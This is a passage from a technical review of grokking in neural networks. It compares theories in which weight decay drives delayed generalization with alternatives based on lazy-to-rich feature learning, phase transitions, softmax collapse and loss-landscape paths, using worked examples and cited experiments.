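Sager and colleagues tried to measure the effect of weight decay more selectively by estimating the norm of only the part of the weights in directions that do not affect the training outputs. By the end of training, this norm was smaller in every setting that grokked than in every setting that only memorized. It distinguished the two outcomes less reliably early in training, when some networks that later grokked had higher values than some that never did.

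How long weight decay acts also affects when a network generalizes. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), a two-layer transformer learning addition modulo 67 generalized at about step 700 with constant weight decay, but only at about step 3,500 when the experimenters concentrated the decay in a limited part of training. Continuous decay therefore sped up generalization but was not essential.

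## Theories in which weight decay drives the change

Experiments show that weight decay and the weight norm affect when a network generalizes, but they don't show why memorization gives way to generalization. According to one family of theories, weight decay causes the change. Training first brings the weights to a setting that fits the training data, and weight decay then moves them slowly through other settings that fit equally well, toward smaller weights. Omnigrok presented this as an intuition, and later work formalized it in theorems.

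### Fast descent and slow drift

For very small steps, gradient descent with weight decay follows the equation

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η. When λ is small, the loss gradient dominates at first. It quickly brings the weights to the zero-loss set, which contains every weight setting that fits the training data perfectly.

If a network has more weights than it needs, these settings usually form a continuous surface. The loss gradient is zero there, so weight decay starts to pull the weights toward zero. Part of this pull points off the surface. Moving that way raises the loss, and the gradient soon pushes back with equal strength. The rest of the pull points along the surface, where the loss stays at zero and nothing opposes it. This leaves

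dθ/dt = −λP(θ)

where P(θ) is the part of the weight vector that lies along the surface. The weights therefore drift on a timescale of 1/λ, which is 1/(ηλ) steps. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, that is 1,000 steps.

The squared norm falls at the rate

d‖θ‖²/dt = −2λ‖P(θ)‖²

Since P(θ) is never longer than θ, the norm falls at most as fast as it would with no training data. It falls much more slowly if only a small part of the weight vector lies along the surface.

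### Three weights and one training example

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates the drift with a model that multiplies each of three inputs by its own weight and adds the results. The model should learn to add any three numbers, but its only training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this example, so the zero-loss set is a plane. Only the weights (1, 1, 1) give the right answer for every input. In four runs from different starting points, the weights first moved to the plane and then directly to (1, 1, 1).

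Suppose training reaches the plane at (2, 2, −1), which is (1, 1, 1) plus a deviation of (1, 1, −2). Because the three training inputs are equal, the loss gradient always points along (1, 1, 1). It can correct the sum of the weights but nothing else. It therefore cancels the pull of weight decay on the (1, 1, 1) part, while the deviation shrinks freely:

θ(t) = (1, 1, 1) + e^(−λt) · (1, 1, −2)

(Musat defines λ so that the same value gives twice as much decay, which makes the exponent −2λt.)

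The table follows the model's answer for an unseen input, (1, 2, 4), whose correct sum is 7.

| λt | Weights | Weight norm | Training error | Answer for (1, 2, 4) | Error on (1, 2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2, −1) | 3.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | (1.37, 1.37, 0.26) | 1.95 | 0 | 5.16 | 1.84 |
| 2 | (1.14, 1.14, 0.73) | 1.76 | 0 | 6.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | (1.05, 1.05, 0.90) | 1.74 | 0 | 6.75 | 0.25 |
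| 5 | (1.01, 1.01, 0.99) | 1.73 | 0 | 6.97 | 0.03 |

The norm almost stops falling while the error is still substantial, because the squared norm exceeds its final value by 6e^(−2λt), which shrinks at twice the rate of the error.

The training error approaches zero only as the weight decay approaches zero. With a squared-error loss and λ = 0.01, the weights would settle at a sum of 2.995 instead of 3.

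### Theorems about the drift

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that training splits into these two phases as λ approaches zero. They make three main assumptions:

- The loss is a smooth function of the weights.
- Without weight decay, the weights would stay bounded during training.
- The points where the gradient vanishes form a smooth surface, and the loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction off it.

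Under these assumptions, the effect of weight decay over any fixed length of training vanishes as λ approaches zero. Over times of order 1/λ, however, the weights start from the point where training without decay would have ended and move along the surface in the direction that lowers their norm fastest. They drift toward points where no small movement along the surface lowers the norm to first order, though the norm there may not be the smallest overall.

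Musat's theorems apply to training with squared-error loss after memorization. They assume a smooth network with at least as many weights as training outputs, very small steps, and very weak weight decay. Musat proves that sufficiently weak decay keeps the weights as close as desired to the set of weights with zero training loss. Near this set, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to it, with an error proportional to the distance from the set. Weight decay alone therefore determines how the weights move along the set.

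Musat also proves that the zero-loss set is smooth for almost every choice of training targets, a property that Boursier and colleagues assume. But the targets in modular addition are all exactly 0 or 1, and this special choice could be one of the exceptions.

Boursier and colleagues tested the two-phase picture on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3. They trained a product of two matrices to match half of its entries, with weight decay λ = 0.001. The product fitted these entries by about t = 1, but its singular values were all large. From about t = 100, all but three began to shrink, and by t = 10,000 the product matched the whole matrix. Weight decay on the two factors thus acted like the nuclear-norm penalty described earlier.

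Musat used a simulation to separate the drift from ordinary training. The network had 512 hidden neurons and learned addition modulo 37 from 70% of the 703 distinct pairs. At every step, Musat set the output weights to the smallest values that fitted the training data exactly, and moved the embedding in the direction that lowered the total norm, so training loss was zero throughout. Test accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The embedding also developed the circles used by the sine and cosine method. This is good evidence that drift along the zero-loss set can turn a memorizing network into a generalizing one.

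It is less clear how closely ordinary training follows this drift. Musat trained small ReLU networks normally and compared each update with the predicted direction. Agreement was strongest while the networks were generalizing and weaker on the plateau that the theory is meant to explain.

### From fixed features to a minimum-norm solution

These theorems do not explain why the first solution generalizes badly. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason that applies to networks with large initial weights. The paper considers smooth networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. It assumes that the initial weights are a fixed vector multiplied by a large number α, the initial output is zero, and weight decay is weak.

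They prove that the network fits its training data early but behaves like a kernel predictor until just before

t = (ln α)/λ

A kernel predictor is a linear model that combines fixed features. Here the initial weights determine the features, so the network learns how to combine them but doesn't learn new ones. Just after this time, the network reaches a solution that meets the first-order conditions for minimizing the norm of the weights while fitting the data. In classification, fitting the data means classifying every training example correctly by at least a given margin.

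Large weights amplify small changes in their direction, with an effect on the output proportional to (αe^(−λt))^L. With α = 100 and L = 2, this factor is 10,000 at the start, 100 when λt = 2.3, and 1 when λt = 4.6. At first, the network can therefore fit its data by changing the direction of its weights by about one part in 10,000, which leaves its features almost unchanged. Once weight decay has removed the amplification, the direction has to change substantially.

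Lyu and colleagues tested this on a 97-by-97 multiplication table, training on 5% of the entries. The model fitted these entries in about 10 steps. The theory predicts that at this stage it fills in all the others with zeros. Test loss dropped after about a million steps. With their settings (α = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001), the formula gives 230,000 steps, about a quarter of the observed number.

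### The norm-separation delay law

Truong and colleagues predict the length of the plateau from exponential shrinkage, as Omnigrok did, but use the squared norm V. Each step of weight decay multiplies V by about 1 − 2ηλ. If the loss gradient has no effect, V falls from its value at memorization, V_mem, to its value after grokking, V_post, in

n = ln(V_mem/V_post) / (2ηλ)

steps. The published law keeps this form but leaves constant factors open and allows a measured rate γ in place of ηλ:

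T_grok − T_mem = Θ((1/γ) · ln(V_mem/V_post))

The symbol Θ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors.

The weak point is the assumption about the gradient. In the three-weight model, shrinking all the weights together would bring their sum below 3, so the gradient has to counteract some of the shrinking. The model's answer for (1, 2, 4) first rounds to 7 when λt = 2.3, by which time V has fallen from 9 to 3.06. Without the gradient, V would fall that far by λt = 0.54.

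Truong and colleagues compared the law with 293 runs, of which 258 were on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. Most used one-layer transformers trained with AdamW on half the table, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1 unless they varied these settings. They report three main fits:

- **Weight decay (R² = 0.97).** Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1 moved generalization from step 12,700 to step 2,100. This is a sixfold change where simple inverse proportionality gives tenfold. At a decay of 2, only three of ten networks grokked, after about 44,000 steps.
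- **Learning rate (R² = 0.92).** Cutting the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 moved generalization from step 840 to about step 100,000. This is a 120-fold change where inverse proportionality gives 20-fold.
- **Norm ratio (r = 0.91).** Across seven moduli from 53 to 127, the delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585, a factor of 3.6. The logarithm of V_mem/V_post fell by a factor of only 1.7.

The high R² for the learning rate is misleading. The fitted line crosses zero near a learning rate of 0.001, so at 0.002 it predicts that generalization happens more than 5,000 steps before training starts.

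The gap between the squared norm and its final level closed by about 0.14% per step, which is about 30% slower than weight decay alone would produce. Decay shrinks individual weights by ηλ = 0.1% per step, so the squared norm should shrink by 0.2%. The slower rate is expected if the gradient was maintaining part of the weights. Truong and colleagues conclude instead that AdamW speeds up the contraction, because they compare the 0.14% with the 0.1% rate for individual weights.

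If we apply the formula with the fitted rates and treat the constant factor as 1, it is wrong in opposite directions for the two operations. For addition modulo 97, it gives a delay of about 1,820 steps, compared with a measured 950. For multiplication modulo 97, it gives about 2,050, compared with 3,320. No single constant factor can correct both. (The paper lists a lower prediction of 1,322 for addition, which matches a rate of 0.2% per step instead of the fitted one.)

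The law also cannot describe networks whose weight norm experimenters hold fixed. These networks still generalize, although *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* found that they do so later at higher norms.

### Predicted and measured times

As calculated earlier, weight decay alone, at 0.1% per step, would bring the norm down to Kataria's median ratio of 0.42 in about 870 steps. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, which had the same decay rate, took roughly 7 to 24 times as long to go from memorization to grokking.

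Other networks come closer to the basic timescale. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports a sweep of 7,560 settings for addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent with squared error, which is close to the setting of the theorems. One example network, with a learning rate of 2.36 and a weight decay of 0.000118, reached 90% test accuracy at step 8,300. Lyu and colleagues also trained a network on addition modulo 97 with plain gradient descent, but used cross-entropy loss. The table compares these times with 1/(ηλ).

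| Source | Training method | Share of table used | 1/(ηλ), steps | Generalization, steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Gradient descent | 40% | 5,000,000 | about 10,000,000 | 2 |
| *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* | Gradient descent | 70% | 3,600 | 8,300 | 2.3 |
| Truong and colleagues | AdamW | 50% | 1,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 |
| Mehendale and Chopra | AdamW | 30% | 1,000 | 6,500–21,000 | 6.5–21 |

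The thresholds for generalization differ slightly, but not enough to explain the last row. The theory allows longer times, because the norm cannot fall faster than it does under free shrinkage. If only a tenth of the squared norm came from the part of the weights along the zero-loss set, the squared norm would fall at a tenth of the free rate. Nobody has measured this share in the transformers, so the theory does not predict their delay.

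The amount of training data is a likely reason for the difference between the two transformer studies, which used the same modulus and rate of decay. In the linear models of *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026), however, the amount of data affects only which directions can drift and how far the weights start from their final values along them, not how fast they drift. The time depends on the logarithm of that distance, so a tenfold longer delay would require an enormous difference in starting distance, and something outside the linear theory must contribute to the delay.

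One possible cause is that cross-entropy keeps pushing the weights to grow, because no finite weights bring the loss to exactly zero. Boursier and colleagues therefore exclude classification tasks that a network can fit perfectly, and Musat covers only squared error.

Adam also departs from the theorems' assumption that gradient steps are perpendicular to the zero-loss set, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. Suppose a model with two weights has a single training input, (1, 2). The gradient is proportional to (1, 2), but Adam's step is closer to (1, 1), so it also moves the weights along the zero-loss line. This movement can help or hinder the drift. Mehendale and Chopra place their simpler network outside Musat's theory because AdamW was effectively taking very large steps late in training and the weight norm grew.

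Momentum matters as well. It adds a fraction β of the previous update to each new one. If the decay comes from a penalty in the loss, Kim shows that momentum accumulates its pull and shortens the drift to about

(1 − β)/(ηλ)

steps, multiplied by a logarithm of the starting distance. With β = 0.9, this is ten times faster than when decay acts directly on the weights. In a modular addition test, the delay scaled as predicted, with an exponent of 1.01 where the theory gives 1. This supports the predicted scaling with η, λ and β, but the theory doesn't cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

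### When a smaller norm helps

The theorems describe where the weights go but don't establish whether the resulting network generalizes. Boursier and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns only optimization and does not imply a lower test loss.

For example, suppose the true rule in the three-weight model is three times the first number instead of the sum. The training example stays the same, so the weights still drift from (2, 2, −1) to (1, 1, 1). The correct answer for (1, 2, 4) is now 3, but the model's answer moves from 2 to 7, so its error grows from 1 to 4.

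Lyu and colleagues produced this reversal, which they call misgrokking, in a trained model. They chose a classification task that suited the early kernel solution but not the later one. The model's test accuracy reached 100%, then fell to nearly 50% with further training. They also point out that in the networks they study, rescaling all the weights does not change which answer scores highest. The same classifiers are therefore available at every norm, so a good range of norms cannot by itself explain generalization.

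Kim divides the directions along the zero-loss set into those that change answers on unseen inputs and those that never change any answer. If every possible input to the three-weight model had equal first and second numbers, the difference between the first two weights would never affect an answer, so shrinking it would lower the norm without improving the model's answers. Even movement in the directions that do change answers can raise the test loss, depending on the data.

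The explanation therefore needs separate evidence that the low-norm solution to a task is also the one that generalizes. For modular addition, Musat's simulation provides some evidence, as does the finding that generalizing circuits produce large logits with a smaller norm. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) instead describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the sine and cosine structure forms. If that is right, weak decay could prevent the structure from forming rather than just delay it.

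### From a smooth drift to a sharp rise

Exponential drift is smooth, so it doesn't by itself explain a sharp rise in accuracy. Suppose the three-weight model's answer counts as correct once it rounds to the right whole number. If its error on an unseen input starts at 5, the answer becomes correct when λt = 2.3. If the error starts at 50, this happens when λt = 4.6. With starting errors ranging from 5 to 50, the rise in accuracy therefore takes as long as the wait before it. With errors ranging only from 4 to 6, the rise happens between λt = 2.1 and 2.5. A sharp rise requires either similar starting errors across the unseen inputs or some process that speeds up the change.

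Lyu and colleagues prove that the transition takes up a shrinking share of the delay as the initial weights grow. But networks trained on modular addition grok from ordinary initial weights, where this result for large weights may not be a good guide. Kim's theory explains the slow fall in test loss but not the jump in accuracy.

In Musat's simulation, test accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps, then took about 1,500 more to rise to 100%. The drift thus reproduced delayed generalization, but not the long plateau and comparatively short rise of the best-known grokking curves.

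## Theories that do not need a shrinking norm

Some networks generalize late even though nothing shrinks their weights, so theories based on weight decay cannot explain every case of grokking. The main alternatives attribute the delay to the network's internal features, which may change much more slowly than its fit to the training data.

### Lazy and rich training

A network's features are the values its hidden neurons compute from an input. A very wide network, or one with large initial weights, can fit its training data by changing each weight very slightly, which leaves the features almost unchanged. This is called lazy training. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features.

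During lazy training, a linear approximation describes the network well:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ is the initial weights, and ∇f(w₀, x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output for input x. These sensitivities stay fixed, so the model only learns how to combine them, as in the kernel predictor described earlier. The dot product of the sensitivities for two inputs, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much training on one input changes the output for the other.

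A model with one weight shows how the scale of the output controls laziness. Suppose the output is α(w² − 1), w starts at 1, and the target is 3. With α = 1, w has to reach 2, and the output becomes twice as sensitive to w. With α = 100, w only has to reach 1.015, and the sensitivity rises by 1.5%.

### Late feature learning

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a network memorizes while it is lazy and generalizes once its features change. They control this with a multiplier α, the laziness parameter (unrelated to the exponents called α earlier).

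Their first example is a network with 100 hidden neurons that learned addition modulo 23 through plain gradient descent on squared error, without weight decay. The network generalized late while its weight norm rose. This is a mild case of grokking, because they trained on 90% of the addition table, leaving only about 53 pairs for testing.

Their main example is a regression task that they could analyze mathematically. The network averages N neurons:

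f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wᵢ · x), where φ(h) = h + κh²/2

The target is ½(β · x)², so it depends only on the component of the input x along one direction, β. With D input dimensions, the strength of the initial kernel's response is about 1/D for linear functions and of order 1/D² for most quadratic ones. A model with fixed features therefore needs on the order of D² examples to learn the target, while a network that turns its weights toward β needs far fewer. Between these two amounts of data, the network can generalize only by changing its features. The network failed to generalize with 50 examples and grokked with 120, and the delay largely disappeared with 500.

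Kumar and colleagues split the test error into parts caused by the wrong overall scale of the weights, their misalignment with β, and a linear response that the target does not contain. Test error first rose because the network was fitting its training data with a linear function. The weights began to align with β after about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, and then test error fell. The weight norm rose in this task too.

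Raising α lengthened the delay, and a small α removed it. Lowering κ, which makes the initial kernel less suited to the task, also lengthened the delay. Multiplying the initial weights by c had about the same effect as multiplying α by c². This offers a different explanation for Omnigrok's results, that large initial weights delay generalization by making the network lazy. In support of this explanation, Kumar and colleagues removed the delay on MNIST by lowering α without changing the initial weights.

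They also nearly eliminated the delay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer by setting α to 0.15. This result is harder to interpret because lowering α also shrinks the logits, which shortened the delay in Truong's temperature experiments. Less lazy training may therefore not be the cause. The transformer also departed from its linear approximation early in training and still grokked. Kumar and colleagues accept that a change from lazy to rich training can produce grokking but is not necessary for it.

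*Li_2*, a later framework for two-layer networks, extends the idea by dividing the rich part of training into a stage in which neurons learn features independently and one in which they interact. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) obtained grokking on modular arithmetic with recursive feature machines, non-neural models that repeatedly adapt their features to the task. Feature learning can therefore produce the delay without a neural network or gradient descent.

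### A delay that can be calculated

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* analyzes a model simple enough that the length of the delay can be calculated. Each input has one useful feature, equal to the label (1 or −1) times a small signal strength s, and d irrelevant features with random values. The model multiplies the useful feature by two weights, u and v, and each irrelevant feature by one weight. The useful feature's contribution to the correct answer is θ = suv. A perfect solution has θ = 1 and no weight on the irrelevant features.

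The irrelevant weights quickly fit most of the training labels through chance correlations. The useful feature grows much more slowly. Without weight decay and with u and v starting equal, it follows approximately

dθ/dt = 2sqθ(1 − θ)

where q is the share of the variation in the labels that the irrelevant features cannot fit. With n training examples, q is about 1 − d/n.

For 400 examples and 360 irrelevant features, q is about 0.1, and the model reaches 95% test accuracy when θ is about 0.83. If s is 0.01 and θ starts at 0.01, reaching that accuracy takes about 3,100 units of time. The delay comes entirely from the weak signal, and raising s to 0.1 cuts the time to about 310 units.

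The weight norm has to rise in this example. The irrelevant weights have a norm of about 3 after the fast phase and then shrink to zero, but with s = 0.01, u and v must each grow to 10 to bring θ to 1, which gives a final norm of about 14. Weight decay would do harm, because it lowers the final value of θ to 1 − λ/(sq), and a decay of 0.001 would reduce θ to zero.

### A jump in the most probable weights

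In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) calculate which weights a trained network is likely to have, without following how the weights change during training. Their networks train with weight decay and random noise added at every step. After enough training, the networks reach equilibrium, where the weights still fluctuate but the probability of each setting stops changing.

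In one of their two models, the target depends on a single direction of the input, through a linear part and a smaller cubic part. For each hidden neuron, let Φ be the component of its incoming weights along that direction. A neuron with Φ near 0 ignores the direction, and one with Φ near 1 or −1 is aligned with it. The probability of each value is proportional to

e^(−d·S(Φ))

where d is the number of inputs and S is a curve whose lowest valleys mark the most probable values. Weight decay pulls Φ toward 0, while the network's remaining error pulls it toward alignment. As the noise falls or the amount of data grows, the distribution of Φ goes through three forms:

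- **One normal distribution.** S has a single lowest valley, at 0, and neurons only fluctuate around it.
- **A mixture.** Valleys near 1 and −1 become as deep as the one at 0. Some neurons are aligned and the rest are not.
- **Full alignment.** Only the valleys near 1 and −1 matter.

In a first-order transition, the most probable state jumps to a different one while conditions change smoothly, as when water boils. The jump happens here because d multiplies the height of the valleys. Suppose d is 150 and the valleys are equally wide. If the valley at 1 lies 0.1 above the valley at 0, the aligned state is about 0.00003% as probable as the unaligned one. If the difference shrinks to 0.01, the ratio rises to 22%, so aligned neurons go from practically nonexistent to common.

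The change takes time to complete because aligned neurons reduce the error, which weakens the pull toward alignment and keeps the valleys equally deep. Rubin and colleagues compare the aligned neurons to droplets that form in a vapor while conditions keep changing.

The theory puts the start of the mixture where

n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN) ≈ 30.2

for the target they tested. Here n is the number of training examples, N is the number of neurons, σ² is the strength of the noise, and σₐ² sets the scale of the output weights. With their values of n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700 and σₐ² = 8/700, this gives σ² = 0.18. The trained networks began to learn the cubic part at about that noise level. The formula also implies that doubling the data has the same effect as halving the noise.

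For modular addition, the strength of each frequency in a neuron's weights replaces Φ. With p = 401, the calculated mixture begins at a noise level of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the error falls by 30% between those levels. The aligned neurons have the cosine weights of the exact solution described earlier. The mixture applies to only one component of each neuron's weights, so a histogram of all the weights may not show it. The two peaks that Salah and Yevick measured in their embeddings more likely reflect the shape of a cosine.

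This calculation describes networks at equilibrium, not during training. The three forms appear in networks trained to equilibrium with different amounts of noise, data or neurons, and a single network may not pass through the mixture as it trains. The calculation does not give the length of a plateau. It also leaves out memorization, because it replaces the training examples with an average over all inputs. For modular addition, this average covers the whole table, so there are no unseen pairs. Rubin and colleagues report that similar changes in features occur with finite training sets, where memorization is possible.

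The theory requires weight decay to keep unaligned neurons near zero, but it does not require the norm to fall. In the first model, a typical neuron's squared incoming norm starts at about 0.5. Alignment adds about 1, so the weights into the hidden neurons grow as the network learns the target.

### Scaling up answers that are already correct

Prieto and colleagues instead ask why many networks never grok without weight decay. They attribute this to the scaling of logits described earlier, which they call naive loss minimization. In the output layers of their networks, the cosine similarity between the updates and this scaling direction reached 0.9, where 1 would mean that the updates only scaled the logits.

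Scaling eventually reaches the limits of computer arithmetic. Suppose a network for addition modulo 113 gives the correct answer a logit 25 higher than every other. After the standard rescaling, the correct answer contributes 1 to the sum of exponentials, and the 112 wrong answers together add about 1.6 billionths. A 32-bit number near 1 cannot represent such a small difference, so the sum rounds to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient with respect to the correct logit become zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes it from a second type of collapse, underflow, in which the exponentials themselves become too small to represent.

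Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, test accuracy stayed at chance. With more data, accuracy began to rise but stopped when softmax collapse set in, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. To test whether the missing gradients were responsible, they blocked the correct answers' gradients in a network that was already generalizing, and its progress stopped in much the same way.

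They then removed the two obstacles separately. To prevent collapse, they replaced the exponential in the loss with a function that grows far more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. For logits of 25 and 0, the exponential gives a ratio of 72 billion to 1, while the StableMax function gives 26 to 1. Networks trained with StableMax grokked on three tasks without weight decay, and their weight norm increased substantially. On modular addition, their output weights were concentrated in a few frequencies, as in networks trained with weight decay.

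To prevent the scaling itself, they removed the part of the gradient g that points along the weights θ:

g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

For weights (3, 4) and gradient (−1, −2), removing the part of the gradient parallel to the weights leaves (0.32, −0.24), which is perpendicular to the weights. A step in this direction changes the direction of the weights and barely lengthens them. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with almost no delay after memorization.

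Under plain gradient descent, a perpendicular step can never reduce the norm, so this experiment is strong evidence that generalization does not require a falling norm. The norm may still matter, because the method also prevents it from growing much. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling up the weights has the same effect as scaling up the logits, so this experiment cannot separate the two.

StableMax changes the loss as well as the arithmetic. Barron and colleagues ran a cleaner test by correcting the rounding error without changing the loss. They trained networks on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. The standard and corrected versions both reached 61% test accuracy. The standard version then hit the rounding limit near step 1,250 and dropped to 23%, while the corrected one continued to 85%. Rounding can therefore reverse generalization, but it does not explain the delay in this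 network, which began to generalize before it hit the limit.

Rounding does not always delay generalization. In Truong's experiments with an artificially high norm, 32-bit networks generalized much earlier than 64-bit ones. One possible reason is that softmax collapse removes only the correct logit's gradient. The gradients that push the wrong logits down remain, and Adam can amplify them into sizable updates.

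The results also limit what the lazy-training account can explain. Prieto and colleagues found that changing α altered when networks overfitted, but without regularization no value produced grokking in networks trained with cross-entropy or in deeper networks trained with squared error. Softmax collapse can explain the failures with cross-entropy but not those with squared error, which involves no exponentials.

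### Features and the layer that reads them

*Two Speeds of Learning* (May 2026) questions whether features stay fixed before a network generalizes. It divides a network into an encoder, which computes the features, and a readout, the final layer that turns them into logits. In this account, both improve throughout training, but the readout fits the training examples before the features are good enough for correct answers on new ones.

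The researchers measured the features by projecting them onto random directions. The critical dimension is the number of directions needed to keep examples with different answers separable at least half the time. A smaller number means the features separate the answers more robustly. The lazy-training account, read strictly, implies that this number should stay nearly constant until test accuracy starts to rise.

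Instead, it fell gradually. Measured on training examples, about 20–80% of the total fall across modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity occurred before test accuracy began to rise. Measured on test examples, the range was about 5–50%. These figures include the memorization phase as well as the plateau, so they do not show how much the features improved on the plateau alone. The low end on test examples, 5%, is also close to what the lazy-training account predicts.

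To examine the readout, the researchers compared the last layer's kernel with the correct labels. A closer match means that training the readout learns those labels faster. The match was much closer for training examples than test examples, especially between memorization and the start of generalization. This gap shrank as the network generalized. The gap was considerably smaller in comparable networks that did not grok.

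The same method suggests that grokking on MNIST is a different phenomenon from grokking on modular addition. In the Omnigrok setup, with 1,000 images and enlarged initial weights, the researchers trained a new, regularized readout on the network's features at several points in training. The readout's accuracy fell before the network generalized, and the critical dimension rose, so the features were getting worse. With ordinary initial weights and the full training set, generalization was not delayed and the features did not deteriorate. Evidence about weight norms from this setup may therefore have little bearing on modular addition.

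### Predictions for the weights

The accounts differ in what they predict for the weights and features:

| Account | Weight norm | Distribution of weights | Alignment with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-decay drift | Falls after memorization | No particular shape | Improves during the drift if low-norm solutions generalize |
| Kumar and colleagues | Can rise or fall | Close to its initial shape while the network is lazy | Changes little at first, then improves |
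| Rubin and colleagues | Grows in aligned neurons | Normal, then a mixture, for one component of each neuron | Appears in some neurons before others |
| Prieto and colleagues | Grows unless something counteracts it | Widens with little change of shape during scaling | Improves slowly, and can stop when rounding begins |
| *Two Speeds of Learning* | No prediction | No prediction | Improves gradually throughout training |

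Whether the weight norm rises or falls distinguishes these accounts less well than the table suggests, because it depends heavily on the weight decay setting. When Prakash and Martin added weight decay of 0.01 to their MNIST experiment, the norm fell or levelled off instead of rising, and the network still generalized late.

Several accounts also give weight decay a useful role. Prieto and colleagues argue that it counteracts the scaling of the logits, so the network generalizes once the two effects balance and the remaining updates can change its answers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it ends lazy training by forcing the kernel to change. In their transformer, raising the decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay before generalization, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

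*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* turns this suggestion into equations for networks trained with squared error. Weight decay prevents the network from fitting its targets exactly. If the kernel responds to part of the target with strength Λ, the share of that part left unfitted in a two-layer network is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

With λ = 0.001, this share is 0.2% for Λ = 1 and 17% for Λ = 0.01. The largest relative errors therefore remain where the current features are weakest. Under the theory's assumptions, those errors strengthen the missing features, which slowly improves the network's answers on unseen inputs.

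The predicted delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ), the same scaling that Kim derived for linear models whose features never change. Measuring how the delay depends on weight decay therefore cannot show whether feature learning causes the delay. To find out, researchers would have to measure the features directly during the plateau.

The most informative runs would use no weight decay and Barron and colleagues' corrected loss, together excluding the drift toward small weights and the rounding errors. If the kernel stayed nearly constant until test accuracy began to rise, that would support the lazy-training account. Steady improvement from the memorization step onward would favor *Two Speeds of Learning*. If a network generalized only after the experimenters removed the scaling direction from its updates, that would support Prieto and colleagues.

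Testing whether the mixture appears during training requires measuring individual neurons. In modular addition, researchers could record the strength of each neuron's main frequency at many points around the rise in test accuracy. If the mixture occurs, these strengths should form two groups, one near zero and one near the final value, with neurons moving from the lower group to the upper one. The average strength would rise in the same way without a mixture if all the strengths increased together.

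## The path through weight space between the two solutions

A network's weights define a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves that point along a path. In a grokking run, the path soon reaches weights that fit the training data, but it takes much longer to reach weights that also give correct answers to unseen examples.

Researchers have three main pictures of how the weights get from memorizing to generalizing. In the barrier picture, high training loss surrounds the memorizing weights, and the network generalizes once something moves the weights across this barrier. In the valley picture, a connected region of low loss leads from memorizing to generalizing weights, and the weights drift slowly along it during training. In the search picture, there is no barrier, but the low-loss region is so large that training takes a long time to reach the part that generalizes.

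### Barriers and ways around them

A simple model multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, and its only training example requires uv = 1. The weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both fit this example. Halfway along the straight line between them, at (1.25, 1.25), the loss, measured as squared error, is 0.32. But the curve uv = 1 also joins the two solutions, and the loss is zero everywhere on it, so there is no true barrier between them. There is a barrier between the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because u must pass through zero on any path from one to the other, and the loss there is 1.

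Extra weights can connect solutions that would otherwise be separated. With a second product, the requirement becomes u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ = 1. The second product can then grow from 0 to 1 while the first shrinks to 0. Next, u₁ and v₁ can change sign, and the first product can grow back to 1 while the second shrinks to 0. The loss stays at zero throughout.

Large networks often resemble this second model. The straight line between two separately trained networks usually crosses a high loss barrier, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes, but researchers can often find a curved path with low loss. One method places points along the straight line, links them as if by springs, and moves each point sideways to lower its loss. Straight low-loss paths occur mostly when two networks share their early training or when researchers reorder one network's neurons to match the other's. *Connecting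 Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) therefore warns against counting two copies of one pretrained network as independent.

Lin and Wang also measured their barriers along straight lines, after pulses of weight decay. These barriers lie between two generalizing networks, so they don't show what separates either network from weights that memorize. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) points out that both networks come from a single training trajectory.

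### The loss between memorizing and generalizing weights

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured this more directly in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*. They trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic tasks with 30% of the data. For each point in training, they computed the loss along a straight line from the weights at that point toward the weights after grokking. The training loss had two separate minima, and only one of them also had low test loss. They conclude that the network is in the other minimum while it memorizes, and that it generalizes when it leaves that minimum.

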